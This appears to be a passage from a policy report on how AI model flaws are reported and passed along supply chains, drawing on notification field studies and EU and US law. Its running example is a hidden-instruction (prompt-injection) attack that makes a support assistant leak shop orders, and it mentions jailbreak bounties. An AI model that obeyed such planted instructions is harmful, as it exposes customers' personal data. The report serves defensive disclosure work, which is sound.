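| Shoppers and people named in the orders | Only through a later notice from the shop or a public advisory |

The report would reach the companies that can change the model but miss nearly everyone who can limit the damage in the meantime. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave to future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data, or products that call somebody else's model, as the support assistant does.

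Adding deployers to the list of recipients would be difficult because the support firm would have to register, state which models it uses, and keep the entry up to date. Longpre and colleagues worry that small developers will struggle to connect their systems to machine-readable reports, and a dozen people selling support software would have even less reason to try. An email with two sentences of advice would suit them better. The provider or reseller already has their billing address, so it could send the email without FLARE-AI knowing the firm exists.

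FLARE-AI therefore works best for the horizontal part of a case, where several model providers share a weakness. For the vertical part, the researcher still has to write to the support firm directly and ask the provider to warn its other customers. The researcher could sensibly include that request in the report itself, with a mitigation the provider could copy into a notice. Otherwise, a provider that has never considered its deployers' exposure may close the report once it has retrained the model.

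### The danger of collecting unfixed flaws in one place

A database of every reported AI flaw would be very useful to an attacker. If 20 reports arrived each week and each flaw took 26 weeks to fix, the database would contain 520 unfixed flaws at any time. The number would keep growing if some flaws were never completely fixed. Longpre and colleagues recognise the danger, and FLARE-AI is "stateless" by default, meaning it can produce a report without keeping a copy on its servers or asking who the reporter is.

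Avoiding a central database removes the single largest target, but each recipient still keeps its own copy of a report. Suppose every recipient has a 1% chance each year of a break-in that exposes its reports. If the break-ins are independent, a report sent to 12 recipients has about an 11% chance of leaking from at least one of them within a year. Adding a central database with equally good security would raise the chance to only 12%. The database would add little risk for any one flaw, but a single break-in there would expose all the flaws at once, and defenders could not respond to hundreds of them in the same week.

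A system that keeps no record of reports also cannot connect one with another. Ten people might find the same hidden instruction in ten different products, and each might take it for a fault in that product. Someone who saw all ten reports would suspect the shared model. Security researchers in the consultation wanted the form to recognise reports that differ only slightly in wording, which requires some record of earlier ones. Notifying an affected company that nobody had thought of when the first report went out also requires a record. The paper's technical appendix describes ways for recipients to retrieve old reports and export them in bulk, so somebody will have to store them.

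CERT/CC already keeps records of its cases and has decades of practice at contacting vendors, which makes it a better place for this work than a new public website. It could match reports using the model's name, the general type of flaw and a contact for the reporter, and leave the working attack with the providers that have to reproduce it. Anyone who stole these records would still learn where to look, as Chainguard did from a hint about PHP, but would have to do more work to build an attack. But a brief record might be too vague to show that two reports concern the same flaw, so CERT/CC's staff would sometimes need to ask for details.

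The US Congress may have to make the same choice. A bill introduced in June 2026 would set up a voluntary federal reporting programme and, according to the summary in House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, a national database of AI flaws. Such a database could greatly help deployers if they could search it for the models they use. Most of that benefit would come from entries about flaws that already have a fix or a mitigation, which are also the safest to publish.

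## Field studies of warning deployers directly

Even a complete database of AI flaws would help only the deployers that searched it. The alternative is to write to deployers directly. No one seems to have tested this with AI products, but security researchers have tested it many times with ordinary software. In the better trials, they delayed warning some organisations and compared how many in each group repaired their systems. Warnings usually led more organisations to make repairs, but most of those warned did nothing.

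### Disclosure and notification

In *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?*, Chen and van der Ham-de Vos (2025) separate two practices that people often treat as one. In disclosure, someone finds a new vulnerability and tells the vendor, which can write a fix. In notification, someone looks for systems that still have a known vulnerability and tells the people who run them. By then the flaw is often public, and criminals may know about it.

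A product may have one vendor and many operators. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos call a disclosure large-scale once it involves five vendors, while notifying operators can easily involve hundreds or thousands of organisations. Operators are also harder to contact. Many vendors publish a contact for security reports, but someone who finds a vulnerable machine may know only its IP address. Public records of who is responsible for that address are often wrong.

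Warning the support firm about the hidden-instruction leak partly fits the definitions of both disclosure and notification. The flaw is new, as in disclosure, but the firm runs the model and did not make it, as in notification. A researcher would have to keep the flaw secret while looking for contact addresses. The trials mostly concern known flaws, so they provide evidence about reaching people and getting them to act, but little about the risk that word of a secret flaw gets out.

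### Warnings to network operators

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, became public on April 7, 2014. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues scanned the internet later that month and found 588,686 vulnerable machines, as they report in *The Matter of Heartbleed*. They excluded devices with built-in software that the owners probably could not patch, which left 212,805 machines. Public records gave 4,648 contact addresses for these. They also excluded Amazon and RIPE, a European internet registry, because neither directly managed the roughly 30,000 machines listed under its name. This left about 150,000 machines in the experiment.

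The team divided the contacts at random and warned one half on April 28 and the other on May 7. Within a day of the first warning, 20.6% of the first half had begun patching, compared with 10.8% of the unwarned half. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%. The second half caught up after its own warning, and both reached about 57%.

The difference at eight days means one email led about 290 of the 2,308 contacts in the first half to act sooner, which is a good result. However, a contact counted as having begun patching once it had patched one machine on its list, even if a hundred others were still vulnerable.

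All seventeen operators who answered a survey had known about Heartbleed and worked on it before the email came, but they had overlooked some machines or did not control them. The list of machines was therefore probably the useful part of the warning. Similarly, a deployer may understand prompt injection well but not know which of its own products is exposed.

After fixing the software, sites also had to replace their secret keys and security certificates, because attackers might already have copied the keys. Of the popular sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month. Of those, 14% kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. A warning should list every step the recipient needs to take, including any that come after the repair.

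Heartbleed was famous, which may have made operators unusually willing to act. *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested warnings about three less famous problems: industrial control systems open to the internet, firewalls that left some connections unprotected, and servers that attackers could use to flood other people's networks with traffic. The most effective warning was a detailed email sent directly to the network's own contact. Up to 18% of contacts acted on it within two weeks, about 11 percentage points more than without a warning.

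Warnings about the third problem made no significant difference. Operators had already heard about it many times, and those who still had vulnerable servers were probably the least likely to care. General warnings about prompt injection could easily be just as ineffective.

Li and colleagues also asked national computer emergency response teams to pass warnings on. This worked less well than writing to operators directly, and sending everything through the American team had no detectable effect. The researchers suspected that the American team had not forwarded the warnings. A second email to operators who had ignored the first did not help either.

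### Warnings to website owners

Small websites probably resemble small AI deployers more closely than large networks do. In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016) studied 43,865 sites that had known flaws and used WordPress, a common publishing tool, along with 925 popular sites that had newly discovered flaws. They divided the sites into five equal groups. For four groups, they wrote to general addresses such as "info@", the registered owner, the hosting company, or a trusted third party such as a national response team. The fifth group received no warning during the trial.

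*Hey, You Have a Problem* found that 25.8% of the WordPress sites were safe after a month, but most of them would have been safe without a warning. Even the most effective route, writing to the registered owner, added only about three percentage points. The main problem was delivery, since only 2,064 of the 35,832 reports (5.8%) reached anyone. When the owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. Multiplying the two rates gives 2.3%, which is close to the gain the team observed.

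Hosting companies and response teams were easier to reach but often failed to forward the reports. The five largest hosting companies, responsible for about a quarter of the sites, did not react. Any plan that relies on a cloud reseller to warn the support firm, and on the support firm to warn the shop, could fail in the same way.

To see whether better emails would help, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues randomly assigned more than 24,000 sites to six styles of email or to no warning (*Didn't You Hear Me?*, 2018). Spam filters stopped some messages, recipients distrusted others, and some owners hesitated to fix a flaw they knew about. Letters, telephone calls and social media did not look more promising. However, Chen and van der Ham-de Vos describe a later trial in which 76.3% of sites were fixed after a letter, compared with 33.9% after an email. That trial concerned a privacy setting,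 so recipients may have worried about breaking the law, and finding the addresses by hand was expensive.

A warning can work well if the repair is easy. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) reports on warnings about PDF files that lure people to harmful pages. Of the files covered by warnings, 29.6% disappeared, compared with 6.1% of the others. Deleting a file is much easier than updating a website, which may explain the large difference. Switching off an assistant's order lookups is also easy, although the support firm would lose a feature its customers want.

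### Two studies from 2026

*The Tragedy of Convenience* (Danish, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes 177 services that sent customers private links by text message. Anyone who obtained such a link could see personal data, and sometimes change it. The team found no usable contact details for 27 of the services and reported the problem to the other 150. Eighteen replied, and seven of those fixed the flaw.

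Only five of the 177 had a security policy section on their website, so most reports went to customer service. One company had received so many fake bug reports that it took this one for a scam. The team phoned some of the companies that hadn't replied and reached staff at four, three of which then acknowledged the problem.

Each service had its own flaw and was hearing about it for the first time, so this was not a mass notification in Chen and van der Ham-de Vos's sense. The study also had no unwarned group for comparison. Some of the 132 services that did not reply may have made repairs, since in the Heartbleed trial 59% of the contacts that never replied had patched something within three weeks. Even so, seven known repairs from 150 reports is probably a realistic guide to what a stranger writing to small deployers can expect.

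Vallet and Monnier (2026), in *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, report no benefit from warnings. In March 2026 they used public data to look for weaknesses at 129 shipping companies, ports and related organisations, and sent reports covering 43 of their internet domains. When they rechecked the serious weaknesses in November, 23 of 44 (52%) were gone at organisations that had received a report, compared with 19 of 35 (54%) at the others.

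These numbers are too small to show that warnings do nothing. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of a warning runs from 24 percentage points worse to 20 points better, which includes a gain as large as the one from the Heartbleed emails. Vallet and Monnier also don't describe random assignment, and they may have missed some reports that were sent. A newspaper published a summary of their findings in April, so organisations without a report could have learned of the problem too.

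The timing matters even more, because a single check after eight months cannot detect whether warnings made companies act sooner, which is mainly what the Heartbleed emails did. If a warned company closed an exposed database in March and an unwarned one closed its database in October, both would count as fixed in November. Acting sooner is an important benefit. In the earlier example, a warning spared the support firm's shoppers 136 days of exposure.

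### What the repair rates are measured against

The raw repair rates above range from about 5% to 76%, but much of that variation is unrelated to the warnings. The table gives comparisons where they exist.

| Study | Comparison | Repaired with a warning | Repaired without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, after eight days | Random halves, one warned later | 39.5% of contacts | 26.8% | 12.7 points |
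| Network operators, 2016 | Mostly random groups | Up to 18% of contacts | About 7% | About 11 points |
| WordPress sites, 2016 | Five equal groups, one unwarned | 25.8% of sites | Slightly less | 3.1 points for the best route |
| Clickbait PDFs, 2024 | Warned and unwarned groups | 29.6% of files | 6.1% | 23.5 points |
| Text-message links, 2026 | None | 7 of 150 services | Unknown | Unknown |
| French maritime sector, 2026 | No random assignment described | 52% of serious findings | 54% | −2 points |

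Chen and van der Ham-de Vos's summary lists mostly raw rates. Its 57% figure for Heartbleed includes contacts that would have patched without a warning. Based on the differences between warned and unwarned groups, it took about eight warnings to get one extra early repair in the Heartbleed trial, and about 32 to get one extra repair in the WordPress trial. Sending that many is worthwhile if each warning is an automatic email, but not if a researcher has to spend an hour finding each address.

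*Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2024) describes an experiment in online advertising that shows how misleading a high success rate can be. It is especially relevant because several companies had to cooperate on the repair. Disreputable websites were sharing a seller's identification number with respectable ones, so advertisers could not tell where their advertisements would appear. Over nine months, the researchers ran the experiment first on the respectable websites, then on the advertising networks that issue the numbers, and finally on the advertisers. In each group, they warned a random two-thirds and left the rest as a comparison.

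The team reports that 81.6% of the warned networks took remedial action. That figure is the share that improved more than a similar unwarned network, and roughly half would do so by chance if warnings had no effect. The average improvement was only 0.7 fewer shared numbers per network. For the websites, the success rate was 54%, and the average website did slightly worse than its unwarned match. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the warnings worked.

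Some websites replied that they wanted to help but could not change the numbers themselves. One small publisher cleaned up its own records and then wrote, "I'm not sure how to contact all the various other players". A shop warned about a leak in its AI assistant would be in a similar position, so a warning should list what each recipient can do alone and whom to ask for the rest.

### Customer lists

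A researcher who wants to warn every deployer of a model has to find them first. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of how hosting companies handle warnings, describes identifying website owners at scale as a well-known challenge. Finding a model's deployers is even harder, because a scan can often detect an old version of WordPress but usually cannot identify the model behind a chat window. No public register links products to models. Cen and colleagues' map of the AI industry comes closest, but it misses many small firms.

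The provider of a hosted model can reach customers through its billing list, which avoids most of the delivery problem that caused the website trials to fail. If 80% of customers opened a warning and 40% of those acted on it, 32% would act, compared with about 2% in the WordPress trial. This estimate is probably optimistic, since the website owners who read their reports may have been unusually conscientious.

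Billing lists have gaps. In Kim's study, retirement notices went astray because contractors had opened the accounts. Billing lists also leave out customers who buy through a reseller. Intermediaries often failed to forward warnings in the trials, so the provider should ask resellers to confirm that they have passed a warning on.

A provider also has more ways to get a response than a researcher does. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin et al., 2019) studied an internet provider that quarantined customers with vulnerable equipment until they fixed it. By Chen and van der Ham-de Vos's count, 86.6% of quarantined customers made the repair, compared with 75.1% of those who received only an email. Both rates are higher than the overall rate for strangers' emails in any of the trials above. Some of these customers would have made the repair anyway, but knowing the sender probably helped.

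A model provider could similarly block a dangerous feature in an old version until the deployer confirmed it had taken precautions. This would protect end users even if nobody at the deployer read the warning, but it could also break a product that was never at risk. Blocking therefore makes sense only for severe flaws, preferably after an ordinary warning has failed.

A trial of direct warnings is still missing for AI, but a provider could run one. If it needed two days to email 10,000 customers, it could send the emails in random order and check whether customers contacted on the first day moved to the repaired version sooner. Nobody would wait longer than they otherwise would have. The provider could not see whether a deployer had tightened its own tool permissions, so it would have to ask.

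An open-weight model has no comparable list of deployers. Its provider could ask people for an email address before they download it, but would miss anyone who got a copy elsewhere or used a fine-tuned version. Scanning the internet would find only model servers that their owners had left open, and researchers would still have to work out whom to contact.

For large notifications, Chen and van der Ham-de Vos advise against mass email and favour the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet and sends reports to organisations that sign up. Shadowserver could help with the open servers. To reach everyone else who runs an open-weight model, the provider has to rely on a public notice, as CERT/CC advises for unknown downstream vendors.

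### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials, which lists a product's components, could help with both kinds of model. If the support firm kept one, it could check in minutes whether a warning concerned its assistant. If it gave the shop a copy, the shop could check for itself. A coordinator with access to many such lists could find affected deployers without the provider's customer records.

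But the list would not show how dangerous a flaw was in a particular product, which depends on what the product lets the model do. The list might also give only a general name for a hosted model, and the provider could change the model without changing that name. A fine-tuned copy could appear under a new name with no mention of the original. Attackers could use public lists to choose targets, so it would be safer to share the lists only with customers and a coordinator.

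The advertising industry already has something similar. Websites and advertising networks publish standard files that show who may sell whose advertising space. Vekaria and colleagues used these files to trace the companies involved, and 79.5% of their warnings were delivered and opened, which they attribute partly to the contact addresses in the files. But many companies do not follow the standards, and some entries are false. One publisher admitted adding whatever lines an advertising company supplied.

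A support firm with a dozen employees would probably treat an AI bill of materials the same way. The firm's provider or reseller could keep the most important entry, the model and version, accurate by filling it in automatically from the firm's requests. The firm would then have to maintain only the parts nobody else can see, such as what the assistant can access and whom to contact about a flaw.

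## Legal duties to pass warnings along the chain

From December 11, 2027, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require manufacturers of digital products to draw up a machine-readable list of at least the top-level components, which might get a firm with a dozen employees to keep one. Manufacturers need not show the list to customers. This and several other laws also require companies to pass on some warnings about flaws. Most of the duties in force in December 2026 are to warn a public authority. Fewer are to warn companies downstream, and most of those apply only after an attack.

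### How data protection law passes a warning along

Under the GDPR, the EU data protection law that has applied since 2018, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller, and a company that handles the data for it is a processor. The shop would normally be the controller of its order records, and the support firm would be its processor. The model provider would often be a further processor, working for the support firm.

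Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a processor that becomes aware of a personal data breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller must then tell the data protection authority, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the controller to also tell the people the data describe, including the person who once received a present from the shop.

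Each company only has to notify an organisation it already deals with, which avoids the search for contact details that kept so many warnings from reaching website owners. But each step takes time, and processors have no fixed deadline. If the model provider took two days to tell the support firm, the firm took two more to tell the shop, and the shop used its full 72 hours, the authority would hear after a week.

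The GDPR also requires no notice until a breach has occurred. If the researcher tested the assistant with two accounts and fake orders, no personal data leaked, so nobody has to send a notice. If an attacker then stole one shop's orders, the support firm would have to tell that shop but not the other shops it serves.

### Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers a hosted model

The Cyber Resilience Act deals with vulnerabilities themselves, but only in products that a company supplies to users. The European Commission explained which products this includes in non-binding guidance adopted on July 27, 2026. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an app installed on a phone is covered, while a web application used only through a browser normally is not.

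The Act also covers a product's "remote data processing", meaning processing on a distant computer that the product needs to work, but only if the manufacturer designed that software or had it designed under its responsibility. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* gives the example of a general storage service rented from another company. Such a service is normally not part of the product, but the manufacturer still has to assess it as a security risk. The same seems to apply to a rented language model.

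Whether the Act covers the support assistant therefore depends on how the shop deploys it, even though shoppers would see the same chat window either way. If shoppers use it only on a web page that the support firm runs, the Act probably does not apply. If the shop installs a plug-in on its own server, the plug-in is a product, and the support firm's servers are probably part of it. The provider's model is still not part of the product.

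The Act can cover a model in one use and not in another. If a model provider offers its own phone app, the app is a product that cannot work without a model the company developed itself, so the model should count as remote data processing. When the provider rents the same model to the support firm, the model is only a service from another company. An attack on the app's users could therefore oblige the provider to warn them, while its business customers would have no right under the Act to hear about the same flaw.

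*AI in every product*, by the law firm CMS, argues that it makes little legal difference whether a company uses a commercial model or an open one. That is roughly true for the company that sells the finished product, which is the manufacturer either way, but less true for the company that made the model. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that someone who gives away open-source software without making money from it has not placed it on the market, and so avoids the manufacturer's duties. It is also unclear whether a file of weights is "software", which the Cyber Resilience Act defines as computer code.

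### Warnings up the chain

Under Article 13(6) of the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share that too. Importers and distributors must tell the manufacturer about vulnerabilities they learn of. These duties begin in December 2027, so in December 2026 they do not yet require a deployer that finds a flaw in a model to report it.

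Addleshaw Goddard lists some exceptions in the Commission's guidance. A manufacturer need not report a flaw to the maintainer if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows, if nobody maintains the component, or if it no longer relies on the original maintainer for fixes. The last exception might apply to a company that has fine-tuned an open-weight model and now maintains its own copy. If that company did not report a flaw, other companies using the original model would lose the benefit of the report.

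The duty fits open-weight models better than hosted ones, because a model the support firm reaches over the internet is arguably not "integrated" in its plug-in. The firm should still report the flaw, but failing to do so may not be illegal.

The EU's AI Act also imposes a duty to pass warnings up the chain, but it uses "provider" and "deployer" differently from most writing about disclosure. Whoever develops an AI system and sells it under their own name is the provider, and whoever uses it professionally is the deployer. The support firm is therefore the assistant's provider, and the shop is its deployer.

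Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell the provider about serious incidents immediately, and then tell the authorities. Deployers must also stop using a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include many tools for hiring staff or assessing students, but not an ordinary shopping assistant.

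This duty is not yet in force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the timetable in July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into certain regulated products.

Even then, a warning might not reach the model's provider. An employer would have to tell the company that sold it the hiring tool, but the AI Act does not expressly require that company to tell the provider. Article 25 requires the company to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information it needs from them, but this mainly helps information flow from the suppliers to the company.

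### Warnings down the chain

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to give users two kinds of notice. First, once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the vulnerability, its severity and what users should do, although it may wait until users have had a chance to install the update. This duty, which also begins in December 2027, applies to vulnerabilities of any severity. If it had applied to Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, Microsoft could not have used its "important" rating as a reason not to tell users about the gaps in the audit log.

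The other notice can come before a fix, and manufacturers have had to give it since September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident must inform the affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. If it does not do so in good time, a national incident response team may warn them instead. A business can be a user, so the shop that had installed the plug-in would be told about an attack. But if a researcher has found a flaw and no attacker has used it, the Act lets the manufacturer wait until there is a fix, even though a flaw in a language model may never be fixed.

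NIS 2, a 2022 EU directive on the security of important organisations, may do more for deployers of hosted models. The Cyber Resilience Act notes that the directive covers cloud services from companies that are at least medium-sized. Article 23 of NIS 2 requires these companies, where applicable, to tell customers who may be affected by a "significant cyber threat" what they can do about it. A hosted model seems likely to count as a cloud service. If it does, its provider may have to send deployers a mitigation for a serious flaw before any attack, because a threat can be significant before anyone carries it out. However, the provider initially decides whether the threat is serious enough, and each EU country applies the directive through its own legislation.

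The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, require model providers to share information rather than send warnings. Under Article 53, a provider must keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that build the model into their systems. The documentation must help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. A tendency to obey hidden instructions is surely a limitation, so the documentation should mention it. But updating the documentation does not necessarily alert those companies to the change. Providers of free, open models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

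The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains how providers can comply. Providers that sign its transparency chapter promise to publish a contact for downstream companies and normally to answer their requests for further information within 14 days. The support firm could ask whether a particular attack works on its version of the model, but it would first need some reason to ask.

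ETSI's EN 304 223, a technical standard that builds on its 2025 specification on AI security, comes closest to what deployers need. It assigns tasks to developers, system operators and others. A developer that finds a threat it cannot resolve must tell system operators, which must then tell end users. The notice should describe the risk and recommend ways to reduce it. Developers must also notify operators of security updates, and operators must tell users before changing a model.

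Under the standard, the model provider is a developer and the support firm is a system operator. Some flaws have no fix, and under the standard that is a reason to warn people. Compliance is voluntary unless a customer writes the standard into a contract or a regulator adopts it. A hospital or bank could demand compliance from its supplier, but the support firm is too small to impose terms on a large model provider.

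### Reports to authorities

Under Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must report an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and give more detail within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe incidents. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty began on September 11, 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

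The national team normally passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, so details could reach 27 teams as well as ENISA. At the invented leak rate of 2% per party, the chance of at least one leak among these 28 recipients would be 43%. Teams that handle secrets every day should leak less often, and the 72-hour report only has to describe the general nature of the attack. The Act also allows a team to delay sharing a report during a coordinated disclosure. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a further regulation, adopted in December 2025, sets the conditions for such a delay.

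The AI Act requires separate incident reports for models and for systems. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, including two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Signatories also promise to make it easy for downstream companies and outsiders to report incidents to them.

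Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aim as an early warning system for those authorities. Reports were due to begin in August 2026. The July changes to the Act postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, but not Article 73 itself, so the reporting duty seems to apply to almost nothing until December 2027.

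Three American states have passed laws about the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 and applies to developers with annual revenue over $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. It requires annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

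Neither California's law nor New York's requires a developer to notify the companies that build on its models, and Illinois's seems to follow the same pattern. The incidents that must be reported are also extreme, such as, in California, a catastrophe that causes mass deaths or a loss of control that injures someone. The support assistant's leak would not qualify, and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal probably would not have either. Californian deployers can expect to learn little from the reports the state receives, because it will publish only anonymised summaries once a year.

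The US government has also set up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, called Gold Eagle. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, told the Treasury and other agencies to form this "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that volunteered (Mayer Brown, 2026). According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, from the law firm Wiley, its purpose is to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities that AI has discovered. That would include the PHP flaws that Chainguard found with an AI model, but it may not include a hidden instruction that subverts the model itself.

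The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) criticised the order for not saying how vulnerabilities would reach defenders. The launch announcement, quoted in Inside Privacy's *White House launches Gold Eagle AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, promised to send defenders prioritised advice about threats and fixes. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts called the government's promises overblown but said the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Carnegie Mellon University expects FLARE-AI and CERT/CC to become part of this reporting chain. For now, nobody has to report an AI flaw to Gold Eagle, and Gold Eagle has no duty to warn deployers.

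### How a researcher's report starts the clock

None of these laws requires an independent researcher to tell anyone. But a researcher's message can trigger a company's duties, because many of them begin when the company becomes aware of a problem. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* warns manufacturers that a customer's complaint or a news story "starts the clock in the same way" as any other source.

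This is slightly too strict, because the company may need to check the claim first. Orrick explains that the Commission wants "becoming aware" to mean the same as in the GDPR guidelines, which allow a short investigation until the company is reasonably certain. The company must also be certain that the vulnerability is actively exploited. According to Freshfields, this requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it, so the researcher's own tests don't count.

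Suppose the researcher tells the support firm about the leak on Monday morning and describes what an attack would look like in the firm's logs. The firm supplied the shop with a plug-in, so the Cyber Resilience Act applies. At noon on Wednesday, the firm's staff find that an attacker has taken 40 orders.

| Time | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|
| Monday morning | The firm has a report of a vulnerability, but no duty to notify anyone |
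| Wednesday, noon | The firm finds the attack and must tell the shop without undue delay |
| Wednesday, 6 p.m. | The firm tells the shop, whose own 72 hours begin |
| Thursday, noon | The firm's early warning to the national team and ENISA is due |
| Saturday, noon | The firm's fuller report to them is due |
| Saturday, 6 p.m. | The shop's report to the data protection authority is due |

The shop must also write to the 40 customers if the risk to them is high. The risk might depend on what the shop sells, since an order for medicine reveals more about a customer than an order for socks.

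Without the description of the logs, the firm in this example might have repaired the leak on Monday and never looked for past misuse, and no deadline would have started. The law therefore gives companies some reason not to look too hard. A small firm, though, may overestimate the risk of searching. CMS gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, but the text published by the Council of the European Union exempts micro and small enterprises from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

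These channels would not reach other deployers of the same model. Addleshaw Goddard notes that a manufacturer has to report a flaw in a component shared with other products only if somebody has exploited it in the manufacturer's own product.

An authority could sometimes find the other companies. Article 23 of the Cyber Resilience Act will let it require a company to name the businesses that supplied it with a product and, where the information is available, those it supplied. This comes close to the register of deployers that researchers lack. But the authority would have to decide to use the power for warnings, and the power does not cover services outside the Act.

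### When a contract forbids a warning

A contract generally cannot cancel a statutory duty. Even if the support firm has promised its model provider to keep security information secret, it must tell the shop about a data breach, and most confidentiality clauses make an exception for disclosures the law requires. The promise does restrict warnings that no law requires, such as telling a deployer about a mitigation before any attack has happened.

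Reward programmes restrict researchers in the same way. In 2025, OpenAI offered a $25,000 bounty for jailbreaks that defeated its protections against biological weapons, under a confidentiality agreement that covered every prompt, answer and finding. Secrecy makes sense for such dangerous material, but a participant who found that the same jailbreak worked on a rival's model would have needed OpenAI's permission to warn the rival. Because attacks on resistant models often transfer to other models, programmes should let participants report a shared flaw in confidence to other providers and to a coordinator.

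Whistleblower laws mostly protect workers. SB 53 bars large developers from using contracts to stop employees who assess critical risks from reporting certain dangers to the authorities. The EU's whistleblower directive similarly protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, and these people can include contractors. Someone who tests a chatbot at home gets little protection from either law, and leaving a vulnerability unfixed does not necessarily break any law.

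The Cyber Resilience Act offers outsiders somewhat more. Article 15 lets anyone voluntarily report a vulnerability to a national team or ENISA, and the recipient must keep the information confidential. Under Article 17, the "mere act of notification" does not increase the reporter's liability. A researcher bound by a bounty's rules might rely on Article 17, but a court could read it as only preventing a report from counting as an admission of fault. The provision also applies only to products within the Act. For a hosted model, the researcher could report to the national coordinators that NIS 2 created, which accept anonymous reports.

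Researchers can avoid this problem most easily by reading the programme's terms before agreeing to them. If the terms forbid telling others, they can report the flaw to the company's ordinary security address instead, though they may have to give up the reward. A researcher who has already accepted the terms can ask for written permission to tell particular companies by a particular date, a request that is harder to refuse than a general one to publish.

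Deployers can also negotiate if they are large enough. Addleshaw Goddard advises manufacturers to review supplier contracts to ensure they receive the vulnerability information they need. The contracts should also let them pass mitigations on to their customers. A support firm without such a clause can still switch off order lookups and tell the shop it did so for security reasons, since this explanation reveals almost nothing about the model.

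### Who must tell whom

The table lists the main duties for a product like the support assistant. They come from EU law unless the table names a state, and the dates show when each duty began or will begin.

| Party | Up the chain | Down the chain | To an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | None | Documentation for companies that build on the model (August 2025); protective measures against significant threats, if NIS 2 applies; data breaches, if it is a processor (2018) | Serious incidents with the most powerful models (August 2025); critical safety incidents in California (January 2026) and New York (January 2027) |
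| Cloud reseller | Vulnerabilities in products it distributes, but probably not in hosted models (December 2027) | The same NIS 2 and data breach duties as the provider | Significant incidents, if NIS 2 applies |
| Application deployer (the support firm) | Vulnerabilities in components, if its product is covered (December 2027) | Data breaches, to the shop (2018); exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, to users of a covered product (September 2026); fixed vulnerabilities (December 2027) | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents in a covered product (September 2026) |
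| Business that installs the product (the shop) | Risks and serious incidents, for high-risk AI systems only (December 2027 or August 2028) | Data breaches that put people at high risk (2018) | Data breaches, within 72 hours (2018) |
| End users and outsiders | None | None | None |
| Independent researcher | None | None | None, but may report voluntarily |
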